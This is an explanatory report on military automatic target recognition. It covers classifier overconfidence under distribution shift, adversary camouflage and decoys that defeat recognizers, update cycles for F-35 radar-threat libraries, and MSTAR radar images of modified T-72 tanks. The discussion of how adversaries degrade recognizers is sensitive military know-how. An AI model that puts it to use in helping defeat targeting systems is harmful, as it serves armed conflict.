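# Military Target Recognition When Adversaries Change Their Equipment

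## How automatic target recognition works and what a change of equipment does to it

Automatic target recognition is software that finds military objects in sensor data, such as video, radar or sonar, and names them. The technology dates from the 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) counted at least 154 military systems that automated some part of targeting, from identifying and tracking an object to, in some cases, attacking it. Use has grown since then. According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), Ukraine's defense ministry claims that models trained on its battlefield data analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets.

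The recognizer is the part of the software that names a piece of equipment. It is built from records or pictures of equipment as it was when somebody measured or photographed it. An adversary can later alter that equipment. Russian crews painted black and white stripes on military trucks in Ukraine in 2026, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones, according to *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. A variant is a known piece of equipment with altered paint, fittings, structure or emitted signal. The update time is the number of days between the adversary's change and the fielding of a recognizer that handles it.

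### Two kinds of recognizer

The older kind of automatic target recognition uses fixed rules to search a library. Engineers store a signature for each target type, and the software checks whether a new measurement matches one of them. SIPRI found that such systems often use simple criteria, recognizing tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emission, and submarines by sound. Combat aircraft carry a threat library, a stored list of signal features that the aircraft compares with the radar signals it receives. These libraries do not update themselves in the field, so a person has to add each new signature.

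The other kind is a model trained on labeled examples. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that developers feed an algorithm a very large number of labeled images, from which it learns which colors, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like. That knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a person cannot read it there as they could read a library entry. Partly because of this opacity, SIPRI could still describe machine learning for target recognition as confined to experiments in 2017, but the Ukrainian figures show that it has since moved well beyond them.

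Many systems have combined the two approaches. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how radar researchers from the 1990s designed the measurements by hand and trained only a simple classifier on them, until neural networks replaced both in the 2010s.

When equipment changes, an analyst who has measured a new radar signal can add one entry to a library and check which existing entries it resembles. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, alters parameters that all its classes share, so training it to recognize a new tank may also change how it classifies an old truck. Developers therefore need to repeat earlier tests after a change, which is called regression testing, to show that what worked before still works.

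### From sensor reading to class name

Suppose an aircraft images a tank at the edge of a wood with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Lincoln Laboratory, a US research center, proposed the classic sequence for processing such images in 1993, and Zhou and colleagues describe its three stages. First, software screens the whole scene for patches that might hold a target. It commonly compares the brightness of each spot with its surroundings, adjusting the threshold to the local background to keep the rate of false detections roughly constant. The tank passes this screen, and perhaps a rock and a metal shed do too. Second, a finer analysis discards patches that look like natural clutter. Third, the software measures features of the remaining patches, such as the pattern of the strongest reflecting points, and assigns each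 one a class.

A neural network usually ends with a step that turns raw scores into confidence. If the network gives class k the raw score z_k, its confidence in that class is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes that the network knows. Take three classes, tank, truck and missile launcher, with invented raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The confidence in "tank" comes to 94 percent. The display shows the operator a box around the object, the word "tank" and that number.

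The software can miss a target, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something that is not a target. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and a looser one does the reverse. Because targets fill only a tiny part of most scenes, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the operator. In an invented example with 20 tanks among a million patches of empty ground, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most 20 correct detections. The software can also detect a real target but assign it to the wrong class, so testers keep a table of which classes it confuses with which.

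### Why a recognizer can be confident and wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a recognizer was trained on and the data it receives in use. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning stays the same, so a military truck with stripes is still a military truck. In concept drift, the meaning changes. For example, if an army captures enemy tanks and drives them, the enemy's recognizer can no longer use a tank's appearance to determine which side it belongs to. Software can often detect covariate shift by comparing incoming data with the training data. Repairing concept drift usually requires newly labeled examples, which cost more.

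A recognizer often does not report low confidence when it is shown an unfamiliar object, because the formula for p_k makes the confidences add up to 100 percent over the known classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognition with unknown classes, writes the model's output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of class y given the image x *and given that the object belongs to the known set C*. The model assumes the second condition and does not test it. Suppose an altered vehicle lowers all three raw scores in the example by three, to 1, −2 and −3. Every class now fits worse, yet the confidence in "tank" is still 94 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

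*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network can become nearly certain about inputs far from anything in its training data. The units in these networks pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes each class score as a linear function within each region. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region with no outer edge and stays there. Unless the top scores change at the same rate, the gap between the best score and the rest then grows without limit, and confidence approaches 100 percent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values have a maximum, so no real image can move that far and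 confidence cannot become arbitrarily high.

A repainted truck is close to the training data, which causes a different problem. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, describe how an object from an unknown class that resembles a known class receives unjustifiably high confidence, because the two overlap in the network's internal measurements. This is probably the more relevant result for target recognition, since most altered or new vehicles look like some vehicle already in the training set.

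A system that matches signatures against a library fails differently. If the altered signature matches no entry, the software cannot identify the object, and a weapon that acts only on matches will not engage it, with no sign that a target was missed. If the engineers set wide tolerances to avoid this, the signature may fall within the limits of a different entry, causing the software to misidentify the object.

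Unknown-target detection is a recognizer's ability to report that an object fits none of its classes. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives the usual rule. Besides the class scores, the model computes a second score s(x) that is large when the input looks foreign. If s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, the model gives its best class name; above τ it answers "unknown". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes one early way to obtain such a score, which is to measure how far the model's internal features for an object lie from those typical of each class and to reject extreme distances. Setting τ is difficult because a low threshold sends many ordinary tanks to the operator as "unknown", while a high one lets variants through under confident labels. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, required that any weapon containing AI be able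 to signal low confidence. For a repainted truck, "unknown" is strictly speaking an error, because the right answer is still "truck", but it is useful because it prompts a person to look.

### What an adversary can change

Surface changes, such as paint and covers, mainly affect cameras that record visible light. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tires on the wings of parked Russian aircraft made it hard for many computer vision models to tell that the object was a plane. She gave no error rate. A heat-sensing camera may show little of a paint scheme. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express made this point about the striped trucks in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian newspaper report.

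Fittings such as cages, external fuel drums and extra armor change a vehicle's outline. Lrytas describes vehicles with branching metal rods, tanks under shed-like shells of corrugated metal, and tanks with spinning cables. Crews added these to survive drone attacks, so a recognizer can become outdated even when nobody is trying to fool it. Added metal also creates new surfaces that reflect radar. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested a radar recognizer on two armored vehicles in variants it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell significantly.

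A new design is different because the recognizer has no specific class for it. At best, it can report a new type of drone as an unknown object, or as a broader class such as "drone" if it has one. Somebody must then create a class for the new type and add examples to it.

Equipment can emit different signals without looking any different. A radar can transmit on another frequency or with another pulse pattern, and a new engine changes a drone's sound. Photographs don't show these changes, so the defender needs a receiver or a microphone within range while the equipment is operating. An adversary may also not use a new signal until it needs to.

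A decoy imitates a real target and can cause a false alarm, whereas a disguised vehicle can cause a miss or a misidentification. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto bare concrete. DARPA, the US defense research agency, gave decoys and background traffic as the reason for TRACE, its now-completed radar-recognition program. It judged the false-alarm rate unacceptably high for both people and machines reading radar images. To avoid mistaking decoys for targets, a recognizer needs examples of the decoys or a second sensor that they do not fool, not just more pictures of real tanks.

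Weather and terrain also shift the data. A 2011 review cited by SIPRI found that target recognition was reliable in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly in worse conditions. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. Fog and snow return every year, so an army can collect examples of them on its own training grounds with its own vehicles. But it does not control when the enemy modifies its equipment, and the enemy can choose modifications meant to defeat the recognizer.

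### The update cycle

Whatever the adversary alters, the defender goes through much the same steps.

1. Notice the change. Drone operators, radar crews and intelligence analysts do this, often after the recognizer has begun to fail. A false alarm at least shows itself when a person looks and finds no target. A miss leaves no trace unless somebody spots the vehicle by other means, and a confident wrong name gives the crew no reason to check.

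2. Collect data. Reconnaissance units supply images or recordings. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a recognizer would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles with the new paint. If no sensor can get near the target, engineers can compute artificial images from a digital model of it. AFRL's *Autonomous Target Acquisition* (2023), a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lists the obstacles: the digital models may be missing or inaccurate, the properties of the materials in the relevant waveband are a further problem, the tools demand great expertise, and somebody must validate the result.

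3. Label the data. People mark each object and name it. The Avengers team in Ukraine's defense ministry lacked the staff for this and drew on volunteers and private companies, for whom it wrote common labeling standards. The account comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Labeling takes longer with radar, because the images mean little to an untrained eye and even specialists make errors.

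4. Retrain. Company engineers or military software teams run the training. Feldman and colleagues warned in 2019 that networks which trained for days on massive datasets could not keep up with a battlefield where both sides adapt. Ukrainian developers have since favored small models and small datasets, which they can retrain quickly, CSIS found. More than 100 companies had access by mid-2026 to Brave1 Dataroom, a secure Ukrainian platform where they train and check models on combat data, according to *Development of interceptor drones*, a news report that relays the defense ministry. Speed carries a risk. A network that trains only on the new pictures may lose its grasp of the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training again on the whole collection reduces that danger and takes longer.

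5. Test. The testers need images that the developers did not use for training. The Avengers team keeps a separate set for this purpose, in which a given tank also appears in other colors, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone netting. Just after a change, pictures of the new variant are scarce, and every picture reserved for testing is one fewer to train on. The regression test on older equipment comes on top.

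6. Approve. A commander, a test authority or a legal reviewer decides whether the updated system may return to use. Much depends on whether the update is a material change, an alteration large enough that an earlier test or approval no longer covers the system. Faster computers do little to shorten this step, since the time goes into waiting for people, test ranges and documents.

7. Distribute. Network operators send the new version out, or maintenance crews load it into each aircraft or drone. Equipment without a data link has to wait for the crew.

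For a library, an analyst who measures the signal and writes an entry takes the place of labeling and retraining. The other steps remain.

CSIS gives one figure from practice, for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and cruise missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to record enough data for training, and afterwards upgrades all the stations remotely. The full update must take longer than a week, because that figure leaves out the time before anyone noticed the new sound and the time spent on training and checking. Zvook also has advantages that most recognizers lack, since its targets fly towards its sensors and every station is on a network.

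### What a slow update costs

Simple arithmetic shows how update time and the adversary's pace combine. Let the adversary change the equipment every T days, and let L be the update time. The recognizer has accuracy a1 when it is current and a0 when it is stale. If L is shorter than T, each period of T days begins with L stale days and ends with T − L current ones, so average accuracy is

[a0·L + a1·(T − L)] / T = a1 − (a1 − a0)·L/T.

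If L equals or exceeds T, every update arrives after the adversary has moved on, and average accuracy is simply a0.

Take invented values: a1 = 0.9, a0 = 0.5 and T = 60 days.

| Update time L | Share of time stale | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 10% | 0.86 |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.70 |
| 180 days | 100% | 0.50 |

When the update time is below 60 days, each day cut from labeling or approval raises average accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point. Reductions that leave it above 60 days add nothing, so a force that cuts its update time from 180 days to 90 still averages 0.50. Building a recognizer that copes better with unfamiliar changes also raises accuracy. With L at 30 days, raising a0 from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the average to 0.80, the same as halving the update time would. The adversary can lower the average by changing its equipment more often. If it can repaint every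 30 days, a 30-day update time gives 0.50 instead of 0.70.

Among other things, the model leaves out that old variants stay in use, because armies don't repaint all their trucks at once. If only a fifth of the vehicles carry the latest change, the loss shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the average at L = 30 is 0.86. An update that comes too late for the newest variant then still helps with the older ones, so the constant 0.50 for slow updates is too pessimistic.

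A real adversary also doesn't change its equipment on a fixed schedule. Humphreys expects the paint to change after the recognizer has caught up. If the adversary waits for each update and then needs r days to respond, the time between changes, T, is the update time L plus r, and the recognizer is stale for L/(L + r) of the time. If r is 30 days and L is 180 days, the average is 0.56. In this case, each day cut from the update time improves the average, however slow the force was to begin with.

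The single accuracy figure also does not show the mix of errors. Two recognizers can have the same average accuracy even though one misses tanks and the other flags buses as targets. The model also treats a1 as fixed, although a team that shortens L by skipping the regression test may field an update that handles the new variant but is worse at everything else.

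## Updating the radar-threat libraries of combat aircraft

Air forces had to keep recognizers up to date for decades before anyone trained a neural network on pictures of tanks. Their recognizer is the radar warning receiver, a set of antennas and a computer that detect nearby radars and show the crew each one's type and location. *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024), an instruction from Luke Air Force Base, a US fighter base, lists two such receivers for the F-16, along with the dispensers that release flares and chaff (reflective strips that confuse radar). Crews load new data into all of these, so an error can lead to the wrong countermeasure as well as the wrong symbol on the display.

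### How a receiver names a radar

A radar sends short pulses of radio energy and detects their echoes. The aircraft's receiver usually picks up pulses from many radars at once, so its computer first groups them by frequency and direction, then looks for a regular rhythm within each group. For each radar, it measures the frequency, the spacing (the time from one pulse to the next), the width (how long each pulse lasts) and the scan pattern (how the signal grows and fades as the beam sweeps past). A rotating search radar produces a peak every few seconds, while a radar tracking the aircraft keeps its beam on it.

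The threat library holds a range of values for each feature of each known radar. In the simplest scheme, library entry i gives feature j a central value c_ij and a tolerance t_ij, and a signal with measured values m_j matches the entry if

|m_j − c_ij| ≤ t_ij for every feature j.

Real receivers use more features and rank the candidates. Here is an invented example with two entries:

| Feature | Entry 1: missile-guidance radar | Entry 2: ship's navigation radar | Measured signal |
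|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9.0–9.4 GHz | 9.3–9.5 GHz | 9.35 GHz |
| Pulse spacing | 400–600 µs | 450–900 µs | 500 µs |
| Pulse width | 0.4–0.8 µs | 0.5–1.0 µs | 0.6 µs |
| Scan pattern | Steady beam | One turn every 2–3 s | Not yet clear |

After half a second, the signal matches both library entries. Only the scan pattern can distinguish them, and the receiver needs about three seconds to detect whether the beam goes away and comes back.

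Radars that do similar work resemble each other because physics limits the designer's choices. To measure distance unambiguously, a simple pulsed radar has to receive each echo before it sends the next pulse. Its maximum range is therefore R = cT/2, where c is the speed of light and T is the time between pulses. An interval of 500 microseconds gives a range of 75 kilometers, so engineers in different countries who want about that range will choose similar intervals.

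The arms trade makes the problem worse, since both sides in a war may own the same model of equipment. The US Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual for the whole update procedure, sorts radar data by color: red for adversaries, gray for other foreign militaries, blue for US equipment and white for commercial equipment. One US squadron keeps data on "blue gone gray", meaning US systems that other countries have bought. The reprogramming centers need data from all four categories, because a receiver with data only on enemy radars could mistake a friendly or civilian one for a threat.

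### How an opponent changes the match

Many modern radars generate their pulses under software control, so operators can change the signal without modifying the antenna. If the crew of the missile radar in the table lengthens the pulse spacing from 500 to 650 microseconds, the radar still works, now with a maximum range of 97.5 kilometers. But its signal no longer matches its own library entry and still matches the navigation radar's, so the receiver may report a harmless ship until it has measured the scan pattern. A spacing of 1,000 microseconds would match neither entry, and the receiver could then report an unknown signal.

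Every new signal also gives the other side a chance to record it. Armed forces therefore keep some settings, called war reserve modes, out of use in peacetime. Defence Security Asia's *F-35 Inability to Detect Russian S-300 Frequencies “Alarming”*, an article on a defense news site, gives the usual reason, that an enemy who knew the real frequencies could prepare countermeasures. The US military had a policy on these modes by 1994, when the US Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming*, a forerunner of the current manual, cited one from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

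F-35 crews may have encountered a war reserve mode in 2022, when the US Air Force sent the jets to Europe around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), an Air Force officer described an SA-20, a version of the Russian S-300 air-defense system, that the jet did not identify, although he knew what it was and intelligence reports supported him. He thought it was "potentially" in a war reserve mode that the Americans had not seen before. The F-35 flagged the system, personnel revised the data and loaded it back into the jet, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the SA-20.

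That update succeeded under favorable conditions. Nobody was shooting at the F-35s, and the crews had already learned from a separate intelligence report what the unknown signal was. If an opponent keeps a radar mode unused until the first night of a war, the defender loses both advantages and cannot begin the update until that night.

### From wartime receivers to a standing procedure

The same contest took place in the Second World War. From 1942, German submarines carried a receiver called Metox, which warned them of Allied aircraft using radars with a wavelength of about 1.5 meters. In early 1943, Allied aircraft began using radars with a wavelength of about 10 centimeters, which Metox could not detect. The submarines did not start receiving a suitable replacement until the autumn.

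*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concludes that speed mattered most in that war. A force had to quickly recognize that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. For present-day AI, the study roughly estimates that developing a software fix or new tactics takes days to weeks, distributing the software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. It gives no estimate for how long it takes to notice the problem, because that depends on luck and on how often somebody checks.

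The US began fitting warning receivers to large numbers of aircraft after Soviet-built SA-2 missiles started shooting down its planes over North Vietnam in 1965. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the newer SA-6 caught Israeli pilots unprepared, partly because their receivers did not recognize its guidance signal. Adapting a receiver of that period often meant changing its circuits. Later digital receivers kept the threat library in memory, so a technician could load a new library on the airfield. By 1994 a standing US Air Force instruction required every agency involved in reprogramming to make it timely, accurate and effective.

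### One update, from intercepted signal to aircraft

The current US procedure is code-named Pacer Ware, and its exercises are called Serene Byte. An update usually starts with intelligence units, which collect radar signals and store them in databases. The 453rd Electronic Warfare Squadron in Texas searches these databases with software that flags new or altered signals. Aircrew can also start an update by reporting after a mission that their equipment failed to identify something.

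The reprogramming center, the unit that maintains the library, then asks intelligence analysts to confirm that the new values represent a true mode of the radar, but starts work without waiting for their answer. Its engineers determine how the change affects each type of receiver. The center and the responsible command choose whether to do nothing, change tactics, rewrite the data or software, alter the hardware, or buy new hardware. Meanwhile, the center sends the flying units a message that describes the weakness and recommends tactics for crews to rely on until a new file arrives.

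If the center decides that the file needs new data, it revises the file and tests it in the laboratory. In the most realistic test, engineers feed simulated radar signals into a real receiver loaded with the new file. They can then check whether the receiver identifies the changed radar correctly and still recognizes the others. The US Air Force accepts a computer simulation or an engineering analysis in place of this test.

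A flight test follows only "if required". It needs radars for the aircraft to detect, and few air forces have access to the enemy's. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2023 edition of an annual chapter by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the aircraft's formal combat trials. Testers used radar signal emulators, ground stations that imitate modern air-defense radars. In 2019 and 2020 the program moved 13 of its 16 emulators from Nevada to a sea range in California for four of the trials, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2020 chapter. Testing on that scale takes longer than a few days.

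The center then posts the file on a classified network, with loading instructions and a statement of what happens if a unit does or doesn't install it. The command sends a message that authorizes the units to load the file but does not order them to. At Luke Air Force Base, maintenance crews may copy the file onto their loading laptops as soon as it arrives, but they may not load it into an aircraft until they receive the message and the operations group commander approves. The 8th Fighter Wing set a goal of reprogramming its first aircraft within two hours of notification.

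Changing only the data does not count as modifying the aircraft, so it requires no modification proposal. Changes to the operational flight program, the software that uses the data, require a formal technical order. The exemption for data saves time, but it rests on the assumption that new data cannot cause faults in the aircraft the way new software can. That assumption is reasonable for a corrected frequency range but less clearly reasonable for a rewritten library.

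### Routine, urgent and emergency updates

The US Air Force gives each change one of three priorities.

| Priority | Typical occasion | How the center works | Time goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Minor errors in normal operations | Includes the change in a scheduled update | A completion date for each update |
| Urgent | A crisis | Normal hours, ahead of most other work | 72 hours after validation, open to negotiation |
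| Emergency | Combat | Around the clock, with all other work stopped | 24 hours after validation, depending on complexity |

Luke Air Force Base tells its crews that several months can pass between the first and last messages of a routine upgrade. In an exercise, the messages may be only hours apart.

The 24- and 72-hour times are goals, and they cover only part of the update process. Counting starts when the command has validated the need for a change, and by then the enemy may have been using the new signal for days or weeks. For emergencies, counting ends when the center releases the file, before any unit has loaded it. An update that meets the 24-hour goal can therefore still reach the last aircraft a week or more after the enemy first used the signal.

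Emergency data changes are faster partly because the center postpones a test. Before fielding a routine or urgent change, the center checks that the file works with the airfield equipment that loads and tests it. In an emergency, it fields the file first and does this check afterwards. The crew may then see a false fault warning, which the center has to tell them to ignore. The change itself still undergoes a laboratory test. This seems sensible, since a false fault warning is less dangerous than a missile radar that the aircraft cannot identify.

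The Air Force wants to make these updates faster. In March 2023 the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which oversees much of this work, was evaluating a process called Agile Integrated Reprogramming to suit wartime timelines, according to Aronson (2023), an officer in the wing. Its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, later described a more ambitious goal in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). He wants to use AI to help deliver updates within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world. Koslov's three hours start at detection, while the manual's 24 hours start later, at validation, so the two targets differ by more than 21 hours.

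### The F-35's mission data files

The F-35's equivalent of a threat library is a set of mission data files called a mission data load. The load identifies friendly and hostile radars, controls how the aircraft's sensors search, and helps combine what they detect. The government-run US Reprogramming Laboratory produces the loads for US aircraft, and an Air Force test unit with Navy members tests them in the laboratory and in flight. A DOT&E text describes this division of labor; a user reposted it in the pilots' forum thread *This really is a turkey isn't it?*.

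The laboratory struggled for years with its equipment. In the summer of 2017 it began work on files for Block 3F, the software version the F-35 was to use in formal combat testing. DOT&E had estimated that the first validated loads for this version would not be ready until June 2018. Its fiscal 2017 report estimated that a fully verified load would take 12 to 15 months, implying completion in the second half of 2018. DOT&E blamed cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. Better signal generators, which imitate enemy radars in the laboratory, had to wait until the program office signed a contract with Lockheed Martin in November 2017. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2019 chapter, the test teams flew the first open-air trial of the formal test in December 2018, after waiting for the final software and mission data.

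Building and verifying a complete load for new aircraft software takes 12 to 15 months, while the Air Force's 24-hour goal applies to the much smaller job of correcting one entry in an existing load. The laboratory's limits affect both. Many radars transmit at the same time in a war zone, and a laboratory that cannot reproduce that density of signals cannot show how the receiver will sort them. Engineers may therefore correct an entry quickly and still not know whether the aircraft will detect that radar's signal among the others.

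By fiscal 2020 the laboratory had received some additional signal-generator channels and better tools. DOT&E still judged it unable to test loads fully under realistic stress and called for significant further investment. The program had budgeted for some of the missing equipment, but too late for the aircraft already in service. The program office had also cut the laboratory's funding, which ended flight-test support for new loads. Losing that support made the laboratory's shortcomings more serious, because flight tests could have caught some of the errors it missed.

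The F-35's software schedule added to the difficulty. The program planned to deliver new aircraft software every six months, but the matching mission data usually took longer and was not part of the six-month test period. The services therefore received a final combination of software and data that had barely been tested together, if at all, and operational testers and combat units found significant problems in it.

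The public record shows only partial repairs. The laboratory received the modest upgrades of 2020 and delivered the loads for the formal combat test, which ended in September 2023. Testers also examined its defenses against cyberattack, and DOT&E's chapter for fiscal 2024 describes a second round of that work. But neither that chapter nor the next one reports that the laboratory can now test under realistic stress or that flight tests of new loads have resumed. DOT&E may have dropped the complaint because the program dealt with it, or may have moved it to the classified F-35 report that DOT&E issued in February 2024.

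DOT&E's latest chapter on the aircraft, *F-35 Lightning II* in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), concerns its main software. The program fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. One software version, 30R08, had been in flight testing for more than 45 months and had gone through at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it during the year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E saw this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. New electronic-warfare functions will also need upgraded hardware, which starts with production lot 19 aircraft.

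The F-35's threat data may still be current despite the delayed software upgrades, because the laboratory can revise data for software already in service. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that F-35s were flying missions over Iran in March 2026 while the upgrades stalled. But the delays limit what new data can achieve. If a new radar signal requires a different way of processing pulses, a new library entry will not help until the software changes too.

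The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2026 that F-35 readiness had fallen. According to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials attributed part of the fiscal 2025 drop to scarce parts, corrosion, and new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays. The finding concerns whether jets can fly their missions at all, not how well they identify radars.

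### Classifying unknown radars with machine learning

An aircraft that could interpret an unfamiliar radar signal by itself would not have to wait for a new library file. Machine learning offers two ways to attempt this. In the first, engineers train a model on the ground with signals from many known radars and then leave it unchanged. When a signal matches no library entry, the model estimates what the radar is doing. For example, rapid pulses from a steady beam suggest that the radar is tracking the aircraft, even if the type of radar is unknown. In the second, the software also learns during the flight. It groups the unfamiliar pulses into a new class and recognizes that class when the signal returns.

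Most public evidence describes goals rather than results. DARPA began its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures program in 2012 to help aircraft recognize and counter unfamiliar radars in flight, and in 2018 the US Navy hired Northrop Grumman to develop machine-learning software for a similar purpose on its EA-18G jamming aircraft. Koslov's three-hour plan is also a goal. Results are scarce partly because of secrecy. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested a neural network that processes intercepted voice communications and left out radar signals, partly so that they could publish an unclassified report. Outsiders therefore cannot say how often radar-recognition software correctly identifies a new radar, or how often it mistakes a harmless one for a threat.

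A model that learns in flight, unlike a fixed model, changes after takeoff, so nobody can test the version the pilot relies on beforehand. Two jets that start with identical software may receive different signals and then identify the same radar differently. Because nobody in the air supplies the right answer, the model can also build on its own wrong guesses. An opponent could transmit misleading signals to spoil the learning. The F-35 gives the objection about testing some weight, because its developers broke working functions with changes they made on the ground, even though they had months to check them.

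Supporters can reply that engineers can test the learning procedure even though they cannot test each result. For example, engineers can leave 10 of 100 known radars out of the training data, play the omitted radars' signals to the software in thousands of simulated flights, and count how often it learns something false. They can also lock the tested library and let the software add only a label such as "unknown, probably tracking" for a new class, so that a mistake cannot erase a correct entry. For the pilot, a cautious guess is better than no identification, which is often the alternative.

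The reply is convincing for warnings to a pilot, who can weigh a doubtful label against other information. It is much weaker if the software uses its new class to choose a jamming signal or a target without human approval. The simulated flights are also an incomplete test, because a war reserve mode may not resemble any of the radars that the engineers held back. Koslov's plan avoids some of these problems by having the wing send out the update. If the three hours allow time for even an automated laboratory test, the crews get a file that somebody has checked, and every aircraft gets the same one.

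## Radar images of modified T-72 tanks

A radar warning receiver measures a few numbers per signal, so an analyst can usually tell which of them an opponent has changed. Changes to a tank are harder to identify in a radar image, because one new fuel drum can alter many pixels. The closest thing to a controlled experiment on this problem comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a program that DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran in the 1990s. Its teams imaged military vehicles from the air, including eleven T-72 tanks in different configurations, and made many of the images public. Researchers have since trained recognizers on one T-72 and tested them on another with documented differences.

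### How fuel drums and a turned turret alter the image

Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses sideways from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes from many points along the flight path. This makes the image as sharp as one from an antenna far longer than the aircraft could carry. Sharpness in distance depends on the pulse's bandwidth B, the range of frequencies it contains:

ΔR = c / (2B).

The MSTAR images resolve details of about one foot, or 30 centimeters, which takes a bandwidth of about 500 megahertz. Sharpness in the other direction depends on the wavelength λ and on the angle Δθ through which the aircraft views the target:

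ΔX = λ / (2Δθ).

At MSTAR's wavelength of about 3 centimeters, the aircraft has to view the tank across an angle of about three degrees to resolve details about 0.3 meters apart. At that resolution, the hull of a T-72, roughly 7 meters by 3.6 meters, covers only about 23 by 12 resolvable spots.

Most of the tank's surface deflects the radar pulse away from the aircraft and looks dark in the image. The bright points come mainly from corners where metal surfaces meet at right angles, because these send the pulse straight back. A fuel drum on the rear deck forms new corners with the hull. Reactive armor, a layer of explosive boxes that disrupts incoming warheads, adds dozens of edges and small flat faces. Both can also hide existing corners from the radar. When the crew turns the turret, its bright points move relative to those on the hull.

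Echoes from the same spot also interfere with each other. The pulse travels to the tank and back, so moving one surface about 8 millimeters closer to the radar shortens its echo's path by half a wavelength, and two echoes that reinforced each other now cancel. Two tanks with the same equipment can therefore produce different images if their crews mounted a drum slightly differently.

The tank's shadow also changes with the depression angle θ, the angle at which the radar looks down. A vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan θ, so a tank 2.2 meters high has a shadow 8.2 meters long at 15 degrees but only 2.2 meters long at 45 degrees. The outline of the turret and drums is therefore much easier to see in the shadow at low angles.

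*Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations* (Bhanu and Jones, 1999) found that some bright points in the radar image moved by no more than one pixel and changed in strength by no more than about ten percent when the turret turned or the fittings changed. A recognizer that relies on these points may identify a modified tank correctly.

### The tanks and the test conditions

*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, lists every vehicle in the public collection by serial number. The MSTAR teams recorded the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996.

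| T-72 serial numbers | Recorded configuration | Images per tank at 15° | Images per tank at 17° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132, S7 | Nominal | 191–196 | 228–232 |
| 812 | Fuel drums | 195 | 231 |
| A05, A07, A10 | Other versions of the T-72 | 271–274 | 296–299 |
| A04, A62, A63 | Other versions, with fuel drums | 274 | 299 |
| A32 | Another version, with fuel drums and reactive armor | 274 | 298 |
| A64 | Another version, also imaged with turret and hatch moved | 274 | 299 |

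Under standard operating conditions, developers train a recognizer on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images of the same vehicles at 15 degrees. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) specifies that the serial numbers and configurations are also the same in both sets. The change of angle lengthens the shadow of a 2.2-meter-high tank by only about a meter.

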